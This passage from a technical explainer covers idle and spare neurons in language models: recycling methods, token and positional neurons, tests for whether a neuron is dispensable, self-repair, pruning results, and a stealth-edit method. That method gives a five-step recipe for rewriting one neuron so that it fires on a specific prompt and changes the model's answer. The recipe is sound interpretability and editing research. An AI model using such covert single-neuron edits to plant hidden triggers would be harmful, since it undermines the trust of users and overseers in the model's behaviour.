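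However, a simpler variant called U-NorMuon, which rescales the rows after Muon's calculation, also eliminated dead neurons but averaged only 55.5%, with 29.1% on MMLU. It reached a lower validation loss than Muon in a smaller, 340-million-parameter model. Keeping neurons alive may help, but most of Aurora's advantage on benchmarks probably comes from something else. Dewulf and colleagues argue that rescaling the rows afterwards distorts Muon's update, a distortion Aurora is designed to avoid.

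### Recycling neurons during training

The idea of recycling idle neurons is older than these experiments. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and its training data change as its behaviour changes. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons appear under these conditions and proposed a remedy called ReDo. At regular intervals, ReDo finds the dormant neurons, redraws their incoming weights from the random distribution used at the start of training, and sets their outgoing weights to zero. This greatly reduced their number and improved performance.

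The gradient formulas explain why ReDo zeroes only the outgoing weights vᵢ. With vᵢ = 0, the recycled neuron adds nothing to the output, so the reset introduces no noise. The incoming weights have no gradient at first, because δ·vᵢ is zero, but the outgoing weights have the gradient ReLU(zᵢ)δ whenever the neuron fires. After one update, vᵢ is no longer zero and the incoming weights can start to learn. If the incoming weights and bias were also zero, the neuron could not learn.

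A related problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new things. It differs from forgetting, which is the loss of things already learned. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated loss of plasticity in image classifiers trained on long sequences of tasks. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, reinitializes a small fraction of the less-used units after every example, and appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely. L2 regularization also helped substantially, especially when combined with random changes to the weights.

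Any recycling method has to decide when a neuron is idle. Farias and Jozefiak reset a neuron when it has been silent for improbably long given its usual firing rate. With a cutoff probability of 1%, a neuron that normally fires once in 100 inputs would be reset after about 460 inputs without firing, and one that normally fires once in 10,000 after about 46,000. Using a single limit for all neurons would mean either resetting the first too late or wrongly resetting the second.

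Some methods avoid resets. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) keeps ReLU when computing the output but substitutes a smoother function's slope when computing gradients, so neurons that are off can still learn. In a toy network of ten layers with two neurons each, training with ordinary ReLU led to the same output for every input, while training with the substitute slope increased activity in every layer. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) uses a penalty that keeps each layer from stretching or shrinking its inputs too much. The penalty acts on the weights directly, so its gradient doesn't vanish when a neuron is off. Unlike weight decay, it can also change the direction of a neuron's incoming weights, which sometimes reactivates the neuron.

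### Tests in language models

Farias and Jozefiak also tested resets on a small language model. They took 32,768 tokens of Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, made each new task by randomly reassigning the words of its vocabulary, and trained the model on 500 such tasks in succession. Their resets outperformed competing methods, much as they had in the image experiments. But each reassignment makes most of what the model learned about particular words useless, which is a far more drastic change than correcting a finished model.

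In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting the embeddings) on real text in eight languages, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but this happened later in the larger models. If the trend continues, a model with one billion parameters would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

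Dormant neurons accumulated in some of these models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted a neuron as dormant if its activation was below 1% of the layer's average. More than 95% of the neurons in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the 106-million-parameter model. They measured this only on Vietnamese text, so some of these neurons may have been active on the training languages.

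Dormancy alone did not explain the slower learning. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth rotation, but the model's ability to learn kept declining. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest ReDo, continual backpropagation and similar methods as possible remedies, but did not test whether recycling the dormant neurons would restore the models' ability to learn.

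## What do n-gram and positional neurons do, and are they spare?

Methods that reuse idle neurons usually select those that fire rarely or weakly. In OPT, though, many of the neurons that fire least have a recognizable function. Some respond to a single word, and others to a token's position in the text, regardless of the words. Voita and colleagues found both kinds using only a record of which neurons fired on which tokens.

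### Finding token detectors

A token detector is a neuron that fires if and only if the input is one of a few tokens. Voita and colleagues tested both directions of this definition on more than 5 million tokens of text. They first selected neurons for which five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of activations. For each of these neurons, they then identified the tokens that make it fire at least 95% of the times they appear. The neuron counted as a token detector if these tokens together accounted for at least 95% of its activations. They excluded the start-of-text token, which triggers many neurons more often than any other token does.

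Suppose the token "weather" occurs 1,000 times in the sample. A neuron that fires on 970 of these occurrences and on 20 other tokens passes, because it responds to 97% of the occurrences and they make up 98% of its activations. A neuron that fires on all 1,000 occurrences and on 200 unrelated tokens fails, because "weather" accounts for only 83% of its activations. A neuron that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers also fails, even if nothing else triggers it, because it misses most occurrences of the word.

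OPT-66B has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.23% of its 2.36 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864 each). The tests are less reliable for rare tokens. A token that occurs once per million tokens appears only about five times in the sample, and a neuron that responds to 80% of the token's occurrences would have a 33% chance of firing all five times.

Most detectors respond to variants of one word. One neuron in OPT-66B responds to "title", "Title" and "titles", and another to "he", "him", "himself" and their capitalized forms. The model's detectors cover over 10,000 tokens, but no layer covers more than about 1,500, and each layer mostly covers tokens that no earlier layer did. So if a detector is lost, there is often no detector for the same word in another layer.

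Larger models have more token detectors. Models with at least 13 billion parameters also have many in the first layer, whereas in smaller models the number rises over the early layers before it falls.

Voita and colleagues extended the analysis to n-grams, or sequences of n tokens. They counted how many different bigrams (pairs of tokens) trigger each neuron. For trigrams (sequences of three), they also searched for detectors, using the same 95% tests but allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Again, larger models had more detectors, and each layer covered mostly new trigrams. The number of covered trigrams jumped at 30 billion parameters. Unlike a token detector, which needs only the current token, a trigram detector depends on attention to bring in the two earlier tokens.

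### Suppressing the current token

The residual stream for a token begins as a representation of that token and must end as a prediction of the next one. To see what the detectors contribute to this change, Voita and colleagues multiplied each detector's outgoing vector by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores. The result shows which next tokens the vector makes more or less likely.

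For example, a neuron in layer 5 of OPT-66B detects "weather" and "Weather", with or without a preceding space. Its outgoing vector gives positive scores to natural continuations such as "patterns" (0.11), "conditions" (0.10) and "proof" (0.07). It gives "weather" itself about −0.07, and only two unrelated word fragments, "bart" and "antry", score lower.

More than 80% of the detectors have outgoing vectors that point away from their own triggers, compared with about half if the directions were unrelated. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes information about the current token. Earlier accounts assumed that this information is only buried as later layers add to the stream.

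Removing the current token's representation from the residual stream would be useful in a model such as GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Any trace of "weather" left in the stream raises the score of "weather" as the next token, but a word rarely follows itself in English.

This evidence comes from weights, not from experiments that switched detectors off. It also assumes that a direction means the same thing in an early layer as at the output, and the earlier tests of the key-value account gave some reason to doubt that. However, if the meanings were entirely different, it would be surprising for so many detectors to point away from exactly the tokens that trigger them. If the interpretation is right, overwriting a detector weakens the model's push towards likely continuations and leaves more information about the current word in the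 stream that later layers take as input.

### Near-duplicates in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They called a neuron universal if its activations over 100 million tokens closely matched those of a neuron in each of the other models. To allow for coincidence, they subtracted the best match found among random mixtures of neurons. Between 1% and 5% of neurons qualified, and in one medium-sized model the count was 1,253 of 98,304.

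The most common type was the "unigram" neuron, which, much like OPT's token detectors, fires almost every time a certain word or word fragment appears and hardly ever otherwise. These neurons were mostly in the first two layers. GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU, and separate training runs produced the same kind of neuron, so token detectors are probably not unique to OPT.

Many unigram neurons had near-duplicates that fired on the same token. These near-duplicates could be spare, and some may be left over from earlier in training, but Gurnee and colleagues found very few exact copies when they compared the neurons' weights. They take this as evidence that near-duplicates respond differently to rarer inputs, or that each makes its own errors and the group is more accurate than any member. Some neurons for the same letters clearly responded differently depending on whether the letters formed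 a whole word, such as "an", or part of a longer one.

An ablation experiment provides limited evidence that universal neurons matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting all of these neurons to zero in GPT-2 Small made its predictions substantially worse, and that removing those in the first layer did the most damage. Because the experiment removed neurons in groups, it doesn't show whether any particular unigram neuron is necessary. The paper also reports that removing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, had little effect, which is hard to believe and makes the comparison less trustworthy.

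### Enrichment and depletion in gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze studied a similar kind of suppression in 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They classified every feed-forward neuron by comparing the directions of its three weight vectors, without running any text through the models. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They treated values between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly perpendicular.

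The sign matters when comparing the outgoing vector with the "up" vector, but not when comparing it with the gate vector. Reversing both the "up" and outgoing vectors leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. That leaves six classes:

| Outgoing vector compared with the "up" vector | Along the gate vector, in either direction | Perpendicular to the gate vector |
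|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Perpendicular | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction it detects, and a depletion neuron weakens it. For example, suppose the gate and "up" vectors both read the same direction, which has strength 1 in the stream. If all the vectors have length 1 and we ignore the rescaling step, the activation is silu(1) × 1, or 0.73. An enrichment neuron then raises the strength to 1.73, and a depletion neuron lowers it to 0.27.

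In the conditional classes, the gate reads a separate direction and acts as a switch. One such neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only if the next word is likely to be a verb. A proportional-change neuron writes along the gate's direction, but its "up" reading determines how much it adds or subtracts. An orthogonal-output neuron writes in a direction it does not read.

In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons write in a direction they read. The share reaches half in some early-middle layers, and more than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. Depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers, and the other gated models follow the same general pattern. But in OPT, the detectors that suppress their triggers are in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze note that most of GPT-2's depletion neurons are also in early layers.

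Gerstner and Schütze attribute the difference to the different internal structure of gated models, but some of it may come from the methods. Voita and colleagues selected neurons by what made them fire, and a detector can write against its trigger without reaching a cosine of −0.5. The classification also records only directions, so it doesn't show how many neurons in the early layers of gated models respond to a single token.

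Many gated neurons have a property that Gerstner and Schütze call double checking, which would help with precise detection. Their gate and "up" vectors are nearly perpendicular but still represent the same concept. For example, if the gate vector is (1, 0) and the "up" vector is (0, 1), a concept in the direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both. A plain neuron with weights (1, 0) and no bias fires for half of all directions. The gated neuron has a strong positive activation only when the input's dot products with both vectors are positive, which is true for a quarter of directions.

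### Positional neurons

The OPT neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text prompted Voita and colleagues to search for others whose firing depends on position. They used encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code in stretches of exactly 2,048 tokens. Their measure was mutual information, which expresses how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires:

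I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

Here T is the number of positions, fₚ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position p, and f is its average firing rate over all positions. If position makes no difference, fₚ equals f at every position and the score is zero. Voita and colleagues selected neurons that scored above 0.05.

Suppose a neuron always fires in the first half of the positions and never in the second, so f is 0.5. For each position in the first half, the bracket is 1 × log(1/0.5), or log 2, and for each position in the second half, the other term gives the same value. The average is therefore log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, the highest possible score for a neuron that is either on or off.

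If a neuron instead fires 60% of the time in one half and 40% in the other, f is again 0.5, and every position contributes 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.02, so the test does not select this neuron. With natural logarithms, the split would have to be about 66% to 34% to reach the threshold.

The same formula shows that the test can miss neurons that depend entirely on position. A neuron that always fires at the first ten positions and never afterwards scores only 0.03, because it is off nearly all the time, so knowing the position removes little uncertainty about whether it fires. It would need to fire at the first 18 positions to pass, or the first 12 if the logarithms are base 2. The search may therefore have missed some of the neurons that prompted it.

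### Neurons that divide up the positions

Voita and colleagues sorted the selected neurons by how their firing rate changes with position. In the clearest pattern, a neuron oscillates between ranges of positions where it fires and ranges where it does not. In the strongest cases, position alone determines whether the neuron fires. Other neurons switch once, for example by firing only before a certain position. Some are always on or always off over some range of positions and vary elsewhere, and the rest change their firing rate without reaching either extreme.

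The second layer of OPT-125M has ten strongly oscillating neurons. Their ranges are similar but shifted, and together they cover every position. Suppose two such neurons repeat every eight positions, with the first on for positions 1–4 and the second on for positions 3–6. At positions 1 and 2 only the first is on, at 3 and 4 both are on, at 5 and 6 only the second is on, and at 7 and 8 neither is. Together they narrow the position within each cycle to two possibilities, and removing either neuron would leave four.

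Voita and colleagues say that none of the ten neurons is redundant. They infer this from the ranges and did not remove any neurons to test whether predictions get worse. Still, each neuron carries information that the other nine do not, so removing one would make the position less certain unless the model can recover that information elsewhere.

Oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models have none, and their positional neurons have broader patterns. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position and more on something meaningful about the text. A 125-million-parameter model trained on a smaller dataset had strong positional patterns after 50,000 and 150,000 batches, but oscillating neurons appeared only in the version trained for 300,000.

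### Position in current models

All OPT models add a vector to each token to encode its position. To test whether positional neurons depend on these vectors, Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model without position encoding. It still developed strong positional neurons, though none that oscillated. Gurnee and colleagues applied the mutual-information test to GPT-2, which also adds position vectors, and found positional neurons concentrated in the first three layers.

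Many current models instead use rotary position embedding, which adds no position vector to the residual stream. It rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens and not on their absolute positions. There appears to be no published mutual-information search for positional neurons in a rotary model, so we don't know how common positional neurons are in these models.

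Information about absolute position can still reach the residual stream, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If tokens spread their attention evenly, the token at position 2 gives half of its attention to the first token, while the token at position 1,000 gives it a thousandth. The strength of the first token's contribution therefore indicates position, but the signal is precise only near the start of the text and becomes almost useless later.

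Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found evidence of absolute position in the attention scores of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, mostly within the first 25 tokens. Part of the effect remained when they let tokens attend in both directions, and they attribute that part to the residual stream. They did not study neurons, but feed-forward neurons read the same stream and so could also respond to position.

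Some neurons in rotary models do respond to the first token. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues found a single neuron in the first block of Llama-2 whose gate perfectly separates the first token from later ones. In a later layer, neurons they call sink neurons greatly enlarge the first token's vector. Later attention then concentrates on that token, which researchers call an attention sink. Ablating the sink neurons made the vector much smaller.

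Researchers disagree about whether position or the token itself triggers this mechanism. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce extremely large activations when placed first, which suggests that position is the trigger. But Ruscio and colleagues moved the special start-of-text token to position 8 in smaller Llama and Mistral models and found a strong attention sink there. An uncommon token in first place produced a much weaker sink. The two studies measured different things in mostly different models, so both findings may be correct.

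Either way, the mutual-information test used for OPT would miss these neurons. A neuron that fires only on the first of 2,048 tokens scores about 0.004, less than a tenth of the threshold. A search of rotary models would need another test, such as comparing each neuron's firing rate at the first few positions with its rate elsewhere.

### Does rare firing make a neuron spare?

Low frequency alone does not make a token detector spare, since it may be the only neuron that performs its function, like the rare-mineral neuron imagined earlier. If "weather" makes up one in 20,000 tokens, and removing its detector raises the loss on the following token by 0.5, the average loss rises by only 0.000025 and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.00025. No ordinary test would detect that change, but the correct next token after "weather" would be about 40% less likely.

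The actual damage could be much smaller. Voita and colleagues did not ablate the detectors, and other parts of the model may compensate for a missing one. The evidence on backups is mixed. OPT's layers mostly detect different tokens, while GPT-2 has many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the start-of-text token. Some of these 105 could be spare even though they fire on every text. Anyone who wants to overwrite a rarely active neuron should first find out what triggers it and measure the damage on those inputs.

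## How can one tell whether an active neuron is spare?

A neuron that fires regularly may still be spare, meaning that the model would perform just as well without it. Researchers use several tests to find such neurons, but each can misclassify a needed neuron as spare.

| Test | A neuron looks spare if | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | It rarely fires | Rare but important functions, such as detecting one word |
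| Mean activation | Its average activation is small | Rare strong activations, and the length of the outgoing vector |
| Weight norm | Its weight vectors are short | How strongly and how often it fires |
| Gradient attribution | The output barely responds to small changes in it | The effect of removing it completely, and backups |
| Ablation | The output barely changes without it | Backups, and inputs outside the test data |

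### Problems with activations, norms and gradients

Mean activation and weight norm both depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For the input (1, 2, −1), neuron A from the first section has an activation of 2 and contributes (1, 0, −2). If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the activation becomes 20 but the contribution is still (1, 0, −2). The neuron's effect is the same for every input, yet its mean activation is ten times higher and its outgoing vector ten times shorter. We can do the same to a gated neuron by rescaling its "up" weights. Multiplying the activation by the length of the outgoing vector removes the dependence on scale, but the product doesn't show whether later layers use what the neuron adds.

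Gradients do take later layers into account. The simplest gradient method multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which estimates the effect of reducing the activation to zero. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers. The correct one leads by 10 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and one neuron contributes 12 of them. The correct answer has a probability of 0.99995, and the gradient of that probability is so small that the estimate predicts a fall of only 0.0005. Removing the neuron would leave the correct answer 2 logits behind, with a probability of 0.12.

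Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the slope over the whole path from zero to the actual value. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied it to the gate weights of gated neurons:

attribution of neuron j = gⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(αgⱼ) dα

Here M(αgⱼ) is the model's highest logit when neuron j's gate weights gⱼ are multiplied by α. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the right-hand side equals M(gⱼ) − M(0), the fall in the highest logit when the gate weights are set to zero. A SiLU gate with zero weights outputs zero, so this is the effect of ablating neuron j alone. Integrated gradients computed this way therefore misses whatever single-neuron ablation misses.

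### Removing one neuron or several

Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the logit of a correct answer that leads by 3. Removing one leaves the answer ahead by 1, but removing both puts it behind by 1, and the model gets the question wrong. If we remove the neurons one at a time and count correct answers, both look spare, even though we can't safely overwrite both. If 1,000 neurons each added 0.01 instead, the model would still answer correctly after losing any 299 of them, but not after losing 301.

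Measuring the lead instead of the answer would reveal these contributions. But the lead can also understate a component's contribution if another component takes over when the first is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the attention heads of GPT-2 Small (the parallel units that make up an attention block). After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model to answer "Mary" instead of "John". Mary's lead averages 2.57 logits over such sentences, and removing all three heads reduces it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

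Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is 1 − 2s, where s is the strength of a signal that an earlier neuron writes to the residual stream. If s is 1 on every token, the sum is −1, so the neuron never fires, its gradients are zero and ablating it changes nothing. But if somebody overwrites the earlier neuron, s falls to 0, the sum rises to 1 and the neuron starts firing. So a dead neuron may be a backup, and even a perfect count of silent neurons would not reveal this.

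Testing every pair of neurons is impractical, since a single block of Llama-2-7B has about 60 million pairs. Gong and colleagues instead start with a set of components they intend to remove. They ablate each remaining component twice, once with the set present and once without it, and look for components whose ablation does more damage when the set is absent. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure based on the intact model alone. They tested only attention heads, but an editor could use the same procedure to find neurons that become more important once a chosen group is removed.

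### Self-repair

Backups are one form of self-repair, in which later components make up for a removed one. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with the fall in the correct next token's logit when the component is ablated. The direct effect is the amount the component's own output adds to that logit. If nothing compensates, the two should be equal. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3.

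Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, though sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. They identified two mechanisms behind self-repair.

One is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and everything that remains is amplified:

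change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the removed direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.3 to the original logit and increases the removed effect to 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure a rough indication.

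The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Pythia-160M in three ways and looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. The normalization factor fell in 100% of cases when they replaced the head's output with zeros, 98.75% when they used its average, and 90.66% when they used the output from unrelated text. Setting activations to zero, the usual way to ablate neurons, may therefore make a component look less important than it is. A single neuron usually changes the length of the stream much less than a head does, but removing thousands at once could have a large effect.

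The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last feed-forward block often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases where that effect was largest. Different neurons did so on different texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a test on a few prompts would miss most of the neurons involved.

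### Later work on self-repair

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does, and that nothing switches on when a component is removed. They asked four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal of these core neurons in steps, rather than just deleting them.

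They followed 81 later units, mostly chosen because their outgoing vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the core signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. These 52 already oppose the core neurons in the intact model, and ablating the core neurons reduces that opposition, much as in anti-erasure. The strength of the link also correlated with how closely a unit's incoming weights matched the core neuron's outgoing vector, so the weights may help to identify compensating neurons before any ablation. But the evidence comes mainly from one task, and Gong and colleagues' proof shows that inspecting components separately can miss a backup.

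Studies also disagree about how much normalization matters. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL on the Mary-and-John task and measured 0.97 logits of repair, about 0.14 of which came from normalization. These figures are probably lower partly because both studies measured the lead of one answer over another. Normalization multiplies the logits of rival answers too, so a 2% increase adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.06 to a lead of 3.

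Gupta and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits to the correct answer's lead. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead still fell by about 0.38 logits. At least on this task, a component that looks spare in a small model could be necessary in a large one.

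### Evidence from pruning

Pruning experiments remove many neurons at once, so they include the effects of joint removal. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, pruned four Qwen2.5 models, two specialized in mathematics and two in programming. They gave each neuron a selectivity score:

score = (mean activation on the target task − mean activation on other tasks) / standard deviation

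Siam and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the activations over each prompt, and removed the lowest-scoring neurons from every feed-forward block. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, out of about 1,300 school mathematics problems and 164 programming problems. The other tasks were question answering and dialogue.

| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
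|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.47 | 84.00 | 85.37 | 62.80 |
| 5% | 93.25 | 82.49 | 81.71 | 47.56 |
| 10% | 92.19 | 82.11 | 79.27 | 45.12 |
| 20% | 85.67 | 68.92 | 65.85 | 32.93 |
| 35% | 57.85 | 22.37 | 43.29 | 6.71 |

The 7B mathematics model lost little accuracy when 10% of its neurons were removed, but the small programming model went from 103 solved problems to 78 after losing only 5%, so not all of its lowest-scoring neurons were spare. Accuracy also understated the damage. With 25% of its neurons removed, the 7B mathematics model still solved 83% of the problems, but it repeated itself endlessly on 46% of them, often after giving the correct answer.

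Random pruning did more harm at every level, so the score is informative. Removing the highest-scoring neurons instead brought the models close to failure at 5% and to collapse at about 10%, while their answers to general questions and their dialogue changed much less. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons did the most damage to those other tasks, so a neuron can be spare for mathematics but needed for conversation.

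Siam and colleagues identify a weakness in the score. A neuron with mean activations of 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 elsewhere gets the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, if both vary equally, although the first is five times as active on the target task. Fine-tuning after pruning recovered much of the lost performance, raising the 7B programming model, which had lost 35% of its neurons, from 43% to 68%. The remaining network could therefore relearn part of the task, but the removed neurons were not spare in the original model.

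Larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy, much as they tolerated more zeroing in the tests by Szatkowski and colleagues. This is compatible with the weaker self-repair that Gupta and colleagues found in larger models, because Siam and colleagues started with neurons that seemed unimportant, while Gupta and colleagues removed heads known to matter. A larger model may have more neurons it can do without and still be less able to compensate for the loss of important components.

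### Neurons whose removal improves a model

Ali and colleagues used their attribution scores in the opposite way, removing the neurons with the most influence on the model's preferred answer. They reasoned that some of these neurons encode shortcuts, such as associating a keyword with an answer, that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. For each task, they calculated the scores from ten examples, then tried removing between 5% and 40% of the top-scoring neurons from one layer at a time. They kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on the same ten examples.

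Accuracy on separate test questions rose for every task tested in Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 75.2% to 82.4%, and Qwen's score on a five-way sentiment test rose from 42.5% to 52.9%. Random pruning barely changed accuracy in these three models. The gains are surprising because only ten examples guided the choice of layer and percentage. Ten examples allow only eleven possible accuracies, and the search for Llama covered at least 256 combinations, so many of them must have tied.

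The scores don't depend on whether the preferred answer is correct, so a neuron that strongly supports wrong answers gets a high score. A high attribution score is therefore evidence that a neuron affects the answer, but not that it is useful. By the definition used here, a group of neurons is spare for a task if removing it improves performance on that task. But Ali and colleagues chose a separate set of neurons for each task and reported the gain on that task, so the neurons they removed for BoolQ may be useful for something else.

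### Keystone neurons

At the other extreme, a model can depend on a tiny group of neurons. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for units among the most active on four prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. They then set more and more of these units to zero until the model failed, and called the resulting group keystone neurons. Their definition of a neuron is unusually broad because it includes every row or column of the attention projections as well as the feed-forward ones.

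Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 keystone neurons, or 0.0072% of the total by this definition. Without them, the model scored zero on all four benchmarks, and its perplexity on web text rose from 11.8 to 522. Guessing would score far above zero on MMLU, one of these benchmarks, which suggests that the model no longer produced readable answers. Removing 90 random neurons reduced its MMLU score only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Searches with different prompts found largely the same neurons, and removing neurons with large weights instead did not cause the collapse.

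Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their averages did as much harm as setting them to zero, so these neurons do more than supply a constant. Perplexity can understate the harm of removing neurons. Without its 126 keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B scored zero on every benchmark, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

Random pruning is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular neuron is safe to remove. In the Llama model, a random set of 90 neurons has less than a 1% chance of including a keystone neuron, and it would take a set of about 9,600 to reach a 50% chance. The selectivity score used by Siam and colleagues also gives no special protection against removing a keystone neuron, because it measures differences between tasks and keystone neurons are highly active on all of them.

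However, Ji and colleagues removed the keystone neurons together. If five of the 90 were enough to cause the collapse, removing all 90 would produce the same result. Joint ablation can therefore exaggerate how many neurons are essential, just as single ablation can exaggerate how many are spare. (Some models do depend this heavily on a single weight, known as a super weight.)

### What a claim that a neuron is spare must state

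A claim that a neuron is spare must specify the data, the tasks and how the tasks were scored. As with token detectors, the data should include the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which perplexity missed failures on knowledge-intensive tasks, and in which accuracy stayed similar although some answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Counting changed answers or measuring KL divergence avoids the second problem.

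A claim of "no measurable loss" also needs a limit on acceptable loss. The 7B mathematics model's loss of 1.2 percentage points after 5% pruning would pass a limit of two points but fail a limit of one. The test must be large enough to check the limit. On 164 programming problems, each problem is worth 0.6 points, so the test can't show that the loss is below 0.1 points. Even if none of 1,300 independent answers changed, up to 0.23% of answers to similar questions could still change, at 95% confidence.

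Finally, the claim must specify whether the neurons were removed singly or together, and whether their activations were set to zero, replaced with an average or replaced with values from another text. For example, a well-specified claim might be that setting 40 named neurons to zero together changes no more than 0.1% of answers on a stated set of 100,000 questions, including 5,000 chosen because they activate those neurons. This would support overwriting any or all of the 40 only if the tests also covered smaller groups, because removing one neuron can do harm that disappears when another neuron with the opposite effect is also removed. After any of the 40 has been overwritten, the others need testing again, since the model may now rely on them to do what the overwritten neuron did.

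## How is a spare neuron rewritten to carry an edit?

To store a correction in one neuron, the incoming weights must make it fire on the input that leads to the wrong answer and on almost no others, and the outgoing weights must push the model towards the right answer. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that sets both without retraining the rest of the model.

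One of their examples uses GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and GELU neurons. Given "The language of X-Faktor was", GPT-J continued with "created by the team of the same name". The answer should have been "Hungarian". The method corrects this in five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the input to a chosen feed-forward block at the last token, "was".
2. In that block, find the neuron whose incoming weights have the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of their absolute values.
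3. Replace these incoming weights with a detector for the recorded input.
4. Use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model answer "Hungarian".
5. Write this vector into the neuron's outgoing weights.

Rewriting a neuron replaces almost all of it, so whether it was dead, dormant or busy hardly affects the correction itself. Its old role does determine what the model loses in the rewrite.

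### The detector

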